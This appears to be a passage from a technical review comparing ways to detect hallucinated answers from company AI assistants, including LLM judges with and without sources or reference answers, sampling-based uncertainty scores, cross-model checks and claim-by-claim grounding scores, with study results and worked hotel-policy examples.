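A judge given the source can be a small model instead of a large language model. Kumar and colleagues also tested an entailment model, which only estimates whether one text follows from another. A program used it to compare each claim in an answer with sentences from the source, and recorded in a graph which sentences supported or contradicted the claim. Each error report listed the sentences it was based on.

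On 390 RAGTruth answers, this system had a recall of 0.927 and raised 5.6 false alarms per error-free answer. Gemini, when shown the source, had a recall of 0.915 and raised 7.5. Without the graph, the same entailment model comparing pairs of sentences reached a recall of only 0.64.

It failed on text that rewords its source. On HaluEval, it flagged 96 percent of the hallucinated summaries but also 92 percent of the correct ones. On LLM-AggreFact, its balanced accuracy was 0.621, well below the 0.795 Gemini scored when given the document. It might suit an assistant that quotes policies closely, but it could reject a correct answer that explains the policy in simpler words.

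### When the assistant acts on the feedback

Some systems send the judge's feedback to the assistant for revision, so a false alarm can make a correct answer wrong. Kumar and colleagues tested one round of this revision on three tasks, with Gemini as the judge. They scored the results with automatic checks, so the judge did not evaluate the effect of its own feedback.

| | Instruction following: requirements met | Question answering: correct answers | Arithmetic: correct solutions |
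|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Feedback from the judge without the source | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Feedback from the judge with the source | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Error report from the automatic check | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The harm was clearest in instruction following. The judge without the source saw only the response, not the instruction. Its feedback led the assistant to fix 90 requirements and break 331, while an assistant told only to revise fixed 98 and broke 56. In a smaller sample with three rounds of feedback, the share of requirements met fell from 85 percent to 73 percent after the first round, 71 after the second and 68 after the third.

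Few companies would give a judge so little information about the task. A more realistic version gave the judge the user's request but not the requirements, such as those on format and length. This can happen when a company keeps its rules in a separate system prompt. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 percentage points.

The question-answering test most closely resembles a company assistant's situation, because the judge saw the question and answer but not the supporting text. The judge's feedback lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. Telling the assistant to revise without any feedback lowered it by 3.0 points, and the difference could be due to chance. The test is therefore not evidence that the feedback did more harm than revising alone.

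The choice of judge made a large difference. When Haiku replaced Gemini, feedback without the source lowered accuracy on the questions by 7.3 points, and feedback with the source raised it by 15.7 points. Gemini's feedback with the source had raised it by only 1.3 points. Two repeat runs with Haiku gave similar results.

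## Experiments that withhold or supply a correct answer

A judge with no source document may still recognise a correct answer if it could have answered the question itself. Several research teams have tested this by having judges assess answers with and without a reference answer.

### Questions the judge can and cannot answer

The most direct test is in *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025; revised April 2026). Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each. One question asks how a two-year lease of telephones affects a company's accounts. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers. An answer counted as wrong if any part of it was wrong.

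Five of the six models then acted as judges. Each judge saw the question and the answer with no reference, with a reference it had written, or with the expert's reference. Because each judge had also answered the questions, the researchers could separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong. The table gives GPT-4o's agreement with the human markers as Cohen's kappa. In the paired test, the judge had to pick the correct answer from two.

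| Reference given to GPT-4o | Single answers, question it got right | Single answers, question it got wrong | Pairs, question it got right | Pairs, question it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| The expert's answer | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

A company monitor rates single answers, so the first two columns of figures are closer to its task. On questions that GPT-4o could not answer, its verdicts were little better than chance when it had no reference answer, and writing its own answer first didn't help. When it was given the expert's answer, agreement rose to 0.81.

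On the questions GPT-4o had got right, kappa averaged over all five judges was 0.46 without a reference and 0.69 with the expert's reference. It was 0.61 with references that GPT-4o had written and people had verified, so whether a reference is correct matters more than whether a person wrote it. A company could therefore let a model draft its reference answers, as long as someone checks them. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 model-written references in the existing benchmark had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

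These judges are now old. A current model could probably answer more of the finance questions and would therefore judge answers to them better, but it still could not answer a question about an unpublished hotel limit. Newer tests on unfamiliar facts are more useful for company question answering.

### A newer judge on solar-cell data

In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (November 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, with 755 questions about perovskite solar cells. Some questions required one number from one paper, and others required a count, a median or a trend across many papers. A program computed the correct answers from 45,441 records of experimental devices, so the answer key did not depend on anyone's opinion.

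Six versions of an assistant, all using Qwen3-14B, gave 4,530 answers, of which 20.4 percent were correct. The judges saw the question and answer alone, with up to eight retrieved passages, or with the answer key instead of the passages. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of wrong answers that the judge passed, and the second is the share of correct answers that it rejected.

| What the judge saw besides the question and answer | Claude Opus 5.5 | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B |
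|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.1%, 30.7% | 45.7%, 41.1% | 58.0%, 22.4% |
| Retrieved passages and any database queries | 8.9%, 33.2% | 30.1%, 40.9% | 25.6%, 44.5% |
| The correct answer and the permitted margin | 0.1%, 2.3% | 10.3%, 16.6% | 17.0%, 7.3% |

Opus made almost no mistakes when it had the answer key. Without the key, it rejected nearly a third of the correct answers, and giving it the passages had no clear effect. This differs from most results in the experiments with source documents. The questions explain much of the difference, since eight passages can't confirm a median taken over hundreds of papers.

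Questions about a single paper are more like the hotel question, and Opus did poorly on those too. It passed 35 percent of the wrong answers without the passages and 30 percent with them. Han and colleagues point out that one paper may report the efficiency of its best cell, a control cell and several others, so an answer can quote a real figure for the wrong device. A travel policy with different hotel limits for different cities would create the same problem. The judge would have to check that the assistant had picked the limit for the right city, and a short extract might not show which city the limit applied to.

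Without the answer key, the two Qwen judges performed close to chance. One version of the assistant answered from memory, without searching, and was right 4.2 percent of the time. Qwen3-14B passed 67.9 percent of that version's wrong answers and ranked it best of the six versions. Some of this may be favouritism, since Qwen3-14B had written the answers it was judging. Judges in the finance study also passed more wrong answers when they graded their own work.

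A team that compares only the judge's estimate of overall accuracy with the true figure can miss these errors. When Opus had the passages, it estimated the assistants' accuracy at 20.8 percent, close to the true 20.4 percent, because the wrong answers it passed roughly offset the correct ones it rejected.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) also supports the finding that a correct answer matters more than a powerful judge. It used JudgeBench, a benchmark for judges, to test fourteen models built for quick decisions. With a reference answer, eleven were right 90 to 93 percent of the time, statistically indistinguishable from Claude Opus. The benefit depended on the task having a single correct answer. On a test of following precise instructions, which many responses can satisfy, one model scored 28 percent with a reference and 50 percent with a checklist.

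### Too generous or too suspicious?

Without the key, Opus was more likely to reject a correct answer than to pass a wrong one, but other researchers have found judges too generous. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026) ran experiments in three languages for *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*. They first assessed what each judge knew about the task, then varied whether the prompt contained a reference answer and where it appeared. Without one, the judges tended to credit wrong answers. Adding one reversed up to 85 percent of verdicts, depending on the setting, and on a sample that people had also marked, the reversals mostly agreed with the human verdicts.

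A comparison of both error rates shows how much judges vary when they have neither a source nor a reference:

| Study and judge | What the judge saw | Correct items flagged | Wrong items passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 | Question and answer | 31% | 11% |
| Han and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Question and answer | 22% | 58% |
| Kumar and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Question and answer | 54% | 17% |
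| Kumar and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | News summary | 80% | 7% |
| Zhou and Lin, panel of three small models | Claim, some with altered numbers | 42% | 43% |

Part of the conflict comes from how researchers measure generosity. If they compare the judge's average score with the human average, the result depends on how many answers are wrong. In the solar-cell study, Qwen3-14B with the key rejected 16.6 percent of correct answers and passed 10.3 percent of wrong ones, so its error rates were those of a strict judge. Yet it overstated the assistants' accuracy, at 25.2 percent instead of 20.4, because most of the answers were wrong. If 80 percent of the answers had been correct, the same error rates would have understated the accuracy, at about 69 percent.

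The prompt also affects which errors a judge makes. The Gemini judge in the table received a list of error types to look for, and on the news summaries the researchers counted every error it reported across three runs, which makes accusations of error more likely. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared prompts on the same judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 13 errors with the basic prompt, nine of them too lenient, and 17 with a long prompt, only five of them too lenient. GPT-5.6 Terra made one error with the basic prompt and 41 with the long one, and in all 41 it rejected something it should have accepted.

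Judge models also differ under identical instructions. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) compared several with legal experts using the same scoring guide. GPT-5.4 wrongly failed 1.3 items for each one it wrongly passed, while the Claude and Gemini judges wrongly failed more than three. But GPT-5.4 was more lenient than people in *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which used it to rate a policy assistant for students on a scale of 0 to 2, with the retrieved text in the prompt. Its average score for correctness was 1.44, compared with 1.24 from people, and the two sets of ratings agreed only weakly (kappa 0.14).

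The rating scale is a less convincing explanation. Girrbach and colleagues found that scores given without a reference cluster near the top of the scale, and a scale with a middle level lets a judge give partial credit to a wrong answer. However, GPT-5.4 used the same scale to rate whether the student assistant's answers followed the retrieved text, and there its average was within 0.04 of the human average. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had one model grade the same answers on three scales, with a list of accepted answers for comparison. Wrong answers averaged 0.03 out of 1 with a yes-or-no verdict and 0.07 on a five-point scale, so the graded scale made the judge only slightly more generous.

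The strongest evidence about the task comes from the solar-cell study, because one judge with one set of instructions made both kinds of mistake. One of the six assistants could query the database of device records. Opus, which saw only the question and the answer, passed 46.6 percent of that assistant's wrong answers. The published figures also allow us to work out the other error rates:

| Answers judged by Opus without the key | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers passed |
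|---|---|---|
| From the assistant with database access | About 16% | 47% |
| From the other five assistants | About 42% | About 7% |

Opus therefore scored one assistant leniently and the rest harshly. Answers computed from a database probably look more complete and precise, even when the query behind them is wrong. Most batches also contained answers from only one assistant, so an overall impression of the batch may have affected the scores. In either case, the scores depended on how the answers looked. When Opus was given the queries and their results, it found errors such as a mean used in place of a median, and the share of wrong answers it passed fell to 26 percent.

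### Why the errors go both ways

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, offer a mathematical model that explains the suspicious judges well. They assume that a judge without a reference works out its own answer and passes the assistant's answer only if the two agree. Let c be the probability that the judge's own answer is right, and let ρ be the probability that it agrees with the assistant when the assistant is wrong. The judge then passes a correct answer with probability c and a wrong one with probability ρ, which gives

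AUROC = ½ × (1 + c − ρ)

The judge does better than chance only if c is greater than ρ. If there are k possible answers and the judge's mistakes fall evenly among the wrong ones, ρ is (1 − c) / (k − 1), and the condition becomes c > 1/k, meaning the judge must be better at the question than someone picking an answer at random.

Suppose a judge guesses a company's hotel limit correctly 10 percent of the time (c) and matches an invented limit 5 percent of the time (ρ). It would reject 90 percent of correct answers, and its AUROC would be 0.525. If the judge and the assistant both tended to give the same wrong figure, ρ could exceed c, and the judge would do worse than chance.

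No judge in the table rejects 90 percent of correct answers, so real judges must also pass answers they would not have given themselves. A judge that has no firm answer of its own can look for something odd and pass the answer if it finds nothing, so it tends to pass wrong answers that look normal. On this explanation, a judge rejects more answers when it compares them with its own or when the prompt tells it to look for errors, and passes more when it checks only whether they are plausible. The explanation fits the results, but none of the studies directly observed which method a judge was using.

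Judges can be too generous even when they have the relevant information. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, describes a test in which 14 models checked feedback on 366 faulty programs. Most of the models nearly always agreed with the feedback, whether it was right or wrong.

Chen and colleagues also found a link between a judge's competence and the type of error it makes. They used judges to decide whether to keep changes to an AI agent's written instructions. Judges with too little knowledge of the subject accepted changes that made the agent worse. One competent judge accepted none of those changes and erred only by rejecting improvements. Opus and the Qwen models differ in roughly the same way in the solar-cell study. But Opus's results with the database answers show that a strong judge can also be generous, so a company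 can't assume that a better model will err toward strictness.

A judge that tends to reject correct answers or accept wrong ones is not much use to a company whose assistant is usually right. Suppose 400 of 10,000 answers are wrong. At Opus's overall error rates without the answer key, the judge would catch about 356 of them and raise about 2,950 false alarms. At its rates for the database answers, it would catch about 214 and raise about 1,500 false alarms. Roughly one flag in nine would be right in both cases. Reviewers would tire of checking some 3,300 flags in the first case, and nearly half of the errors would be missed in the second. To find out which tendency a judge has, Chalamalasetti and Vajjala advise testing it on a sample with reference answers before using it without them.

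### When the reference is wrong or out of date

A reference answer can also mislead a judge. Krumdick and colleagues had people edit the expert answers to look similar but reach a wrong conclusion. On the questions GPT-4o had got right, the five judges' average kappa fell to 0.21, below the 0.46 they reached with no reference. They mostly erred by rejecting correct answers that disagreed with the altered reference. Occasionally a judge identified the reference as wrong and did not follow it.

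*Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) found much the same with judges that checked the values AI agents pass to other software, such as a date in a booking request. When the researchers replaced the correct value in the reference with a wrong one, the judges' acceptance rate on two benchmarks fell by 15 to 57 percentage points for correct values and rose by 20 to 58 for wrong ones. These values depend on the agent's earlier steps, so the judges could not have learned them in training and had little basis for rejecting the reference.

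Real reference answers are wrong mainly because they are incomplete or out of date. Feng and colleagues took answers from a public dataset of general-knowledge questions and had people look up the facts for 400 of them. They estimate that about 30 percent of the answers the dataset marks as incorrect are correct. Their judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, saw the question, the answer and the dataset's list of accepted answers. Depending on the scale, it deducted an average of 0.16 to 0.20 from the full mark of 1 for correct answers but gave wrong answers only 0.03 to 0.07. When it could also consult a note based on Wikipedia, the deduction for correct answers fell to 0.08.

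In the hotel question, if the company raises its limit from 160 to 180 euros and nobody updates the reference answer, the judge will probably flag answer A, which is correct, and pass answer E, which comes from the old policy. Companies therefore have to update their reference answers when their policies change.

### When the company's rule is unusual

The swapped-reference study by Lee and colleagues, described earlier, shows the opposite problem, in which judges disregard the reference. GPT-4o often rejected answers that matched the replacement reference. The researchers deliberately kept only replacements that contradicted what the judges would have answered, and people checked every item.

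Several results indicate that this conflict caused the errors. Accuracy hardly fell when the replacement was the answer the judge would have given. Accuracy fell more when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. Judges also followed the reference more readily on facts that change quickly than on facts that never change, probably because they had learned the changing ones less firmly.

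These patterns explain why the judges in the other studies followed wrong references. They were grading hard finance questions or task-specific values, on which their built-in knowledge was weak. Likewise, a judge can only roughly estimate a company's hotel limit, so it will probably accept a reference that gives 180 euros, or even an unusually low 95.

The danger is greater when a company's rule contradicts what is true almost everywhere else. Suppose a company in Europe works Sunday to Thursday, and its assistant correctly tells an employee that the office is closed on Friday. A judge with a strong prior that offices open on Fridays might reject the answer even though the reference confirms it. Employees are also most likely to ask about such rules, since they can't guess them.

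The choice of judge makes the largest difference. Qwen3 30B's accuracy fell by 19.1 points on science questions with plausible replacements, which are closer to company facts than random replacements are. A version of the same model that reasons before answering lost only 3.5 points. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, with either kind of replacement. Size alone didn't help, and some larger models did worse than smaller ones from the same family.

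Changes to the prompt were less reliable. A firmer instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points with random replacements, but only from 22.0 to 20.2 with plausible ones. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the loss to 17.8 points with plausible replacements but increased it to 66.2 with random ones, because the reasoning led GPT-4o to reject the reference more often when it seemed more absurd.

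A company can run a small version of this experiment on its own judge. For each of the company rules that differ most from common practice, it would write one answer that follows the rule and one that follows common practice, then check that the judge passes the first and rejects the second when given the correct reference. Without the reference, the judge would probably reject the correct answers and pass the ones that follow common practice.

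## Detecting errors from repeated answers and model confidence

Some detectors measure whether the assistant gives the same answer when asked the same question again, or how much probability the model gave to the words it wrote, rather than use a judge's rating. These uncertainty scores can contain information that a judge without the retrieved passages lacks, because the assistant had those passages in its prompt when it answered.

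### Ten answers to one question

A model normally picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Its answers should agree if it learned a fact well, but if it is inventing a hotel limit, it may write 180 euros once and 220 the next time. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, uses this to look for hallucinations by drawing several more answers to the question and checking whether they are consistent with the original.

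Comparing the wording is unreliable, since "180 euros a night" and "up to €180 per night" mean the same. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, groups the answers by meaning. An entailment model compares the answers in pairs, and two answers join the same group if each follows from the other. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, give a simple version of the formula, in which p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group:

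entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Suppose five of ten answers to the hotel question give 180 euros, three give 220 and two give 200. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.03. If no two answers agreed, the entropy would reach its maximum of ln 10, or 2.30. Bouchard and Chauhan divide the entropy by this maximum and subtract the result from 1 to get a confidence score, here 0.55.

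If all ten answers give the false limit of 220 euros, they form one group with a share of 1. Since ln 1 = 0, the entropy is 0 and the confidence score is 1, the best possible score.

Entropy also describes the whole set of answers rather than the one the employee received. With the 5–3–2 split, the entropy-based confidence score is 0.55 whether the assistant sent 180 or 220. A simpler measure, the share of the other answers that match the one sent, would be 4 in 9 for 180 and 2 in 9 for 220. The difference between the measures matters most for one-off slips. If the assistant sent 220 and the other nine answers say 180, the confidence score is still 0.86, but the share of matching answers is 0.

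### Token probabilities and self-ratings

A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each one a probability. Multiplying these probabilities penalises long answers, so a common score is their geometric mean, the n-th root of the product of n probabilities. Perplexity, another common score, is 1 divided by this mean. Suppose an answer has five tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.99, 0.40 and 0.99, and the 0.40 belongs to the number 220. The geometric mean is 0.82, which looks safe because the other tokens were easy to predict. The lowest probability, 0.40, identifies 220 as the doubtful token.

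Another method asks the model whether its own answer is true and reads the probability it gives to the word "True". Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, compute it from the raw scores t and f that the model assigns to "True" and "False" before converting them to probabilities:

P(True) = 1 / (1 + e^−(t − f))

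If t is 3 and f is 1, P(True) is 0.88, but the share of such answers that are correct can differ from 88 percent. For ten open models, the average gap between P(True) and actual accuracy was 0.27 to 0.37, depending on the dataset. Asking for the verdict in a different language, with nothing else altered, changed the gap by up to 0.04, so a multinational company could get different scores for the same answer.

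A model can also state its confidence in words or as a number, but this works poorly with small models. In *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026), stated confidence had an average AUROC of about 0.53 for two Llama models on seven benchmarks, compared with about 0.65 for perplexity and 0.70 for semantic entropy.

### Errors that repeat

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how poorly these scores detect errors that a model repeats. They drew 15 extra answers for each wrong answer and called the error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original. The table gives the range of AUROCs for four models answering trivia and science questions from memory.

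| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

The drop for semantic entropy follows largely from its definition, since Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the samples agreed. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) reports a similar split, 0.34–0.55 versus 0.80–0.96, and acknowledges that it is partly mechanical for the same reason. The drops for token probability and P(True) are more informative because those scores were not used to select the errors.

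Among models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues found that larger ones made far fewer errors that varied across repeated answers, but about as many that stayed the same. A company that upgrades its assistant to a larger model may therefore have fewer errors overall, but sampling may miss a larger share of them.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found this pattern on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Students in a graduate course collected 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The largest model gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time on 77 percent of the questions, and 48 percent of those answers were wrong. It was wrong on 52 percent of all questions, so high agreement hardly helped identify the right answers. When the smaller GPT-4.1 mini was told to reason step by step, 28 percent of its high-agreement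 answers were wrong.

Some of this agreement came from the test format. When Ding shuffled the answer options, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer on only 56 percent of a smaller set of questions, so the repeated answers had partly matched on the option's letter rather than its content. Free-text answers to company questions don't have that problem, but a model can still give the same false answer repeatedly.

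### Uncertainty scores against judges

Bouchard and Chauhan, of the American health company CVS Health, compared these methods with judges in the study behind their free software toolkit, uqlm. They took 1,000 questions from each of six public datasets: arithmetic problems from GSM8K and SVAMP, multiple-choice questions from CSQA and AI2-ARC, and questions with short factual answers from PopQA and NQ-Open. Four models answered every question once and then 15 more times. The three judges saw only the question and the answer and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the answer was to be correct. Bouchard and Chauhan define a hallucination as any nonfactual content, so their test measures whether answers are true rather than whether a source supports them.

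In 24 comparisons, covering four models and six datasets, an uncertainty score had the highest AUROC of any single method 16 times and a judge eight times. But there were up to seven uncertainty scores and only three judges. If all the methods were equally good, an uncertainty score would still come first about 16 times by chance. So the result is good evidence that uncertainty scores can compete with judges, but weak evidence that a particular score will beat a particular judge.

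The rankings also changed with the data. For answers from Gemini 1.5 Flash, the lowest token probability was the best detector on SVAMP and the geometric mean was best on AI2-ARC. GPT-4o as a judge did best on Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers to CSQA. A weighted average of several scores, similar to the Trustworthy Language Model, beat its components in 18 of the 24 comparisons, but the team needed graded answers to set the weights.

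The sampling methods failed when a model's answers did not vary. Gemini 1.5 Flash repeated its answer 99 percent of the time on CSQA and nearly always on AI2-ARC, and the methods' AUROCs fell to between 0.46 and 0.56. For the judges, the worse a model was at answering a dataset's questions, the worse it judged other models' answers to them, which matches the experiments with reference answers.

All of these models answered from memory. A company assistant that copies a limit from a retrieved policy will probably give more consistent answers, which could make sampling less useful than it was here.

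### When word overlap decides what is wrong

Many published results for these detectors depend on how researchers labelled the answers. A common method uses ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. Researchers often label an answer a hallucination if its ROUGE score is below 0.3. A correct answer that adds a sentence about booking could score below 0.3 because most of its words are not in the reference.

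Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, had three people assess 200 answers, including many on which ROUGE and GPT-4o mini disagreed. The assessors found errors in 40 percent of the answers that ROUGE labelled as hallucinations and 74 percent of those that GPT-4o mini, which judged by meaning, labelled as hallucinations. The researchers then tested existing detectors against the labels from each method. The table gives average AUROCs on three question sets. EigenScore measures how much a model's internal states differ between sampled answers.

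| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, GPT-4o mini labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, GPT-4o mini labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| EigenScore | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

The largest drop was for perplexity with Mistral on NQ-Open, from 0.852 to 0.584. That is a fall of 31 percent, but the paper reports 45.9 percent because it divides by the lower figure. Semantic entropy had the smallest drop, and with Llama its score did not fall on average.

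Length explains much of the inflation. Answers of more than 100 tokens almost always got a ROUGE score below 0.3, whether or not they were correct, so a detector that responded only to length looked accurate. Wrong answers also tend to be longer. When the models had first seen five example answers, the average length of the sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, not far below semantic entropy's 0.77 and 0.73. A company that tests one of these detectors should check whether counting words works just as well.

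The uqlm comparison used datasets that a program could grade. Such grading is reliable for numbers and multiple-choice letters but more prone to error on the two datasets with free-text answers.

### A trained judge with no source

Labels also affect one of the strongest recent results. *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to detect hallucinations from the question and answer alone. The model chooses criteria such as factual accuracy and consistency of dates, weights them, and scores the answer from 1 to 10. The final score is the average of five runs. On four public datasets, the method's average AUROC was 0.88 for answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 0.90 for answers from Qwen3 8B, compared with 0.73 and 0.75 for semantic entropy.

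The detector needs no source when it runs, but it was trained on questions with reference answers. The training target was a program's score for each answer's similarity to the reference, and the same similarity measure determined which test answers counted as hallucinations. When the researchers used the model DeepSeek-V3 to provide the labels instead, the detector's AUROC on trivia questions fell from 0.86 to 0.80. The AUROC for perplexity fell from 0.81 to 0.54, which supports the findings of Janiak and colleagues.

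An AUROC of 0.80 is good for a small model, but the test used public questions. In the paper's example, an assistant answers that the 1948 Winter Olympics were in Norway. They were in Switzerland, so the detector gives the answer the lowest score.

### Agreement between different models

When a model repeats a mistake, a different model may not share it. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5 14B consistently gave the same wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6 percent of the time. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) therefore proposes calculating entropy over answers from several models instead of one. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks with long answers. When a single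 model's samples agreed, disagreement between models was higher on wrong answers than on correct ones, and adding this disagreement to the single-model score improved detection.

In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) tried an approach that needs less computation. A second model reads the answer without writing anything, and its word probabilities are used to calculate perplexity, a measure of how unlikely it finds the answer's words. The table compares this method with others for pairs of models in which the second was clearly more accurate. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

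| Method | General knowledge (MMLU) | Trivia with a passage | Trivia from memory | Arithmetic (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model's P(True) | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Second model's perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Second model answers, program compares | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Having the second model answer the question and comparing the two answers worked best on three of the four tests. On arithmetic, the second model was often much better than the first, so a disagreement usually meant the first was wrong. The second model's perplexity failed to detect errors well when both models had similar gaps in their knowledge. When Qwen 7B checked Mistral 7B's trivia answers, AUROC was 0.42, worse than chance, while a measure of Mistral's own uncertainty reached 0.85.

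Models from different companies can also share errors. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions they both got wrong (71 percent), compared with the 38 percent expected by chance. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 6 of 12, or half, which could be coincidence. These rates are much higher than the 9.6 percent in Tan and colleagues' study, partly because Ding's multiple-choice questions had only three wrong options each. Ding also counted only questions that both models got wrong, whereas Tan and colleagues included those that the second model answered correctly.

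To check an answer about a company's private hotel limit, the second model needs the same passages as the assistant. Without them, it can check the answer no better than a judge without the source.

### What the extra calls cost

| Method | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None, if the model's provider supplies them |
| P(True) | One short call |
| Second model's perplexity | One reading of the question and answer |
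| Second model's own answer | One full answer |
| Semantic entropy with ten answers | Nine full answers and up to 90 entailment checks |

For 10,000 employee questions, semantic entropy would require 90,000 extra answers, each with the retrieved passages in the prompt, while a judge would require 10,000 calls. Drawing fewer samples saves money but makes errors harder to detect. For GPT-4o's answers to CSQA, Bouchard and Chauhan's sampling methods had AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.57 with one extra answer and 0.75 to 0.80 with 15. A program can also stop sampling once the answers clearly agree. In Ding's simulation, this cut the number of samples from 50 to about 20 without making the majority answers less accurate.

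### Missing and outdated passages

An uncertainty score can help when a company has not stored the passages behind an answer, provided that it computed the score when the assistant answered. In the example of the two companies, a judge sees "220 euros" in both cases, but one assistant's prompt contained a policy with 220 and the other's contained one with 180. If the second assistant wrote 220 by a slip, it probably gave that number a low probability, and most repeated answers would contain 180. The score can therefore differ between the companies even though the judge's input is the same.

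Asking the model again later, without the passages, would not recover this information. Its guesses about the limit would vary regardless of whether the original answer was right. The company could repeat the search, but then it could also give the passages directly to a judge.

The likely results for the hotel question depend on what the search returned:

| What the search returned | Likely repeated answers | Result |
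|---|---|---|
| No policy, and the assistant guesses | Various limits | Flagged |
| The current policy, but the assistant slips and sends 220 | Mostly 180 | Flagged by the match rate, perhaps not by entropy |
| The outdated policy | 160 every time | Passed |
| The limit for another city | The same wrong limit every time | Passed |

In the last two cases, the assistant copies its source correctly, so token probabilities will probably be high as well. A second model given the same page would agree. Tan and colleagues' models had no retrieved passages, so their results are only indirect evidence. However, the entropy calculation does not depend on why the answers agree, so entropy is 0 whether all ten answers are 160 euros or all ten are 180.

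Irrelevant passages are easier to notice than outdated ones. *URAG* (2026) added ten random documents to the ten that each search returned, and on two of three test sets most systems became less accurate and less certain. An outdated policy doesn't cause that uncertainty, because it answers the question clearly.

Rewording the question may help if the new wording changes what the search finds. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes SAC3, a method that rephrases the question and also compares answers from different models. If the company's index still contains both policies, one wording might bring up the page with 160 euros and another the page with 180, and the answers would disagree. If the index contains only the old page, every wording will lead to 160.

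## Checking answers against the source document

Repeated answers and word probabilities can show that a model was unsure, but not whether its answer matches a source document, such as the company's travel policy. A grounding check splits the answer into claims, finds the relevant passage for each, and tests whether the passage supports the claim. It then reports the share of claims that are supported.

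### Claim by claim

The faithfulness score in Ragas, which Es and colleagues published alongside their relevance score, uses two prompts. In the first, a model receives the question and the answer and writes one or more short statements for each sentence of the answer. The model needs the question to turn an answer like "180 euros" into a claim that can be checked, such as "The nightly hotel limit is 180 euros."

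The second prompt contains the retrieved passages and the list of statements. For each statement, the model writes a brief explanation and then decides, yes or no, whether the passages support it. If |S| is the number of statements and |V| the number that the passages support, the score is:

F = |V| / |S|

Ragas gives the model everything the search returned, and the model has to find the relevant passage itself. Other systems first pick out the sentences most similar to each claim. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, this worked almost as well as supplying the full source.

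Suppose the search returned the current policy for answers A to D and the outdated one for E.

| Answer | Claims | Supported claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 180 euros | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, 220 euros | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, 180 euros and a true fact found in no document | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D, the meal allowance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E, 160 euros | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Checking against the source document catches B. Relevance scores miss it, and a judge without the source can only guess. D passes because it follows the policy, so a team still needs a relevance score to find it. E passes because its claim matches the page the judge received. Whether C triggers an alarm depends on the threshold.

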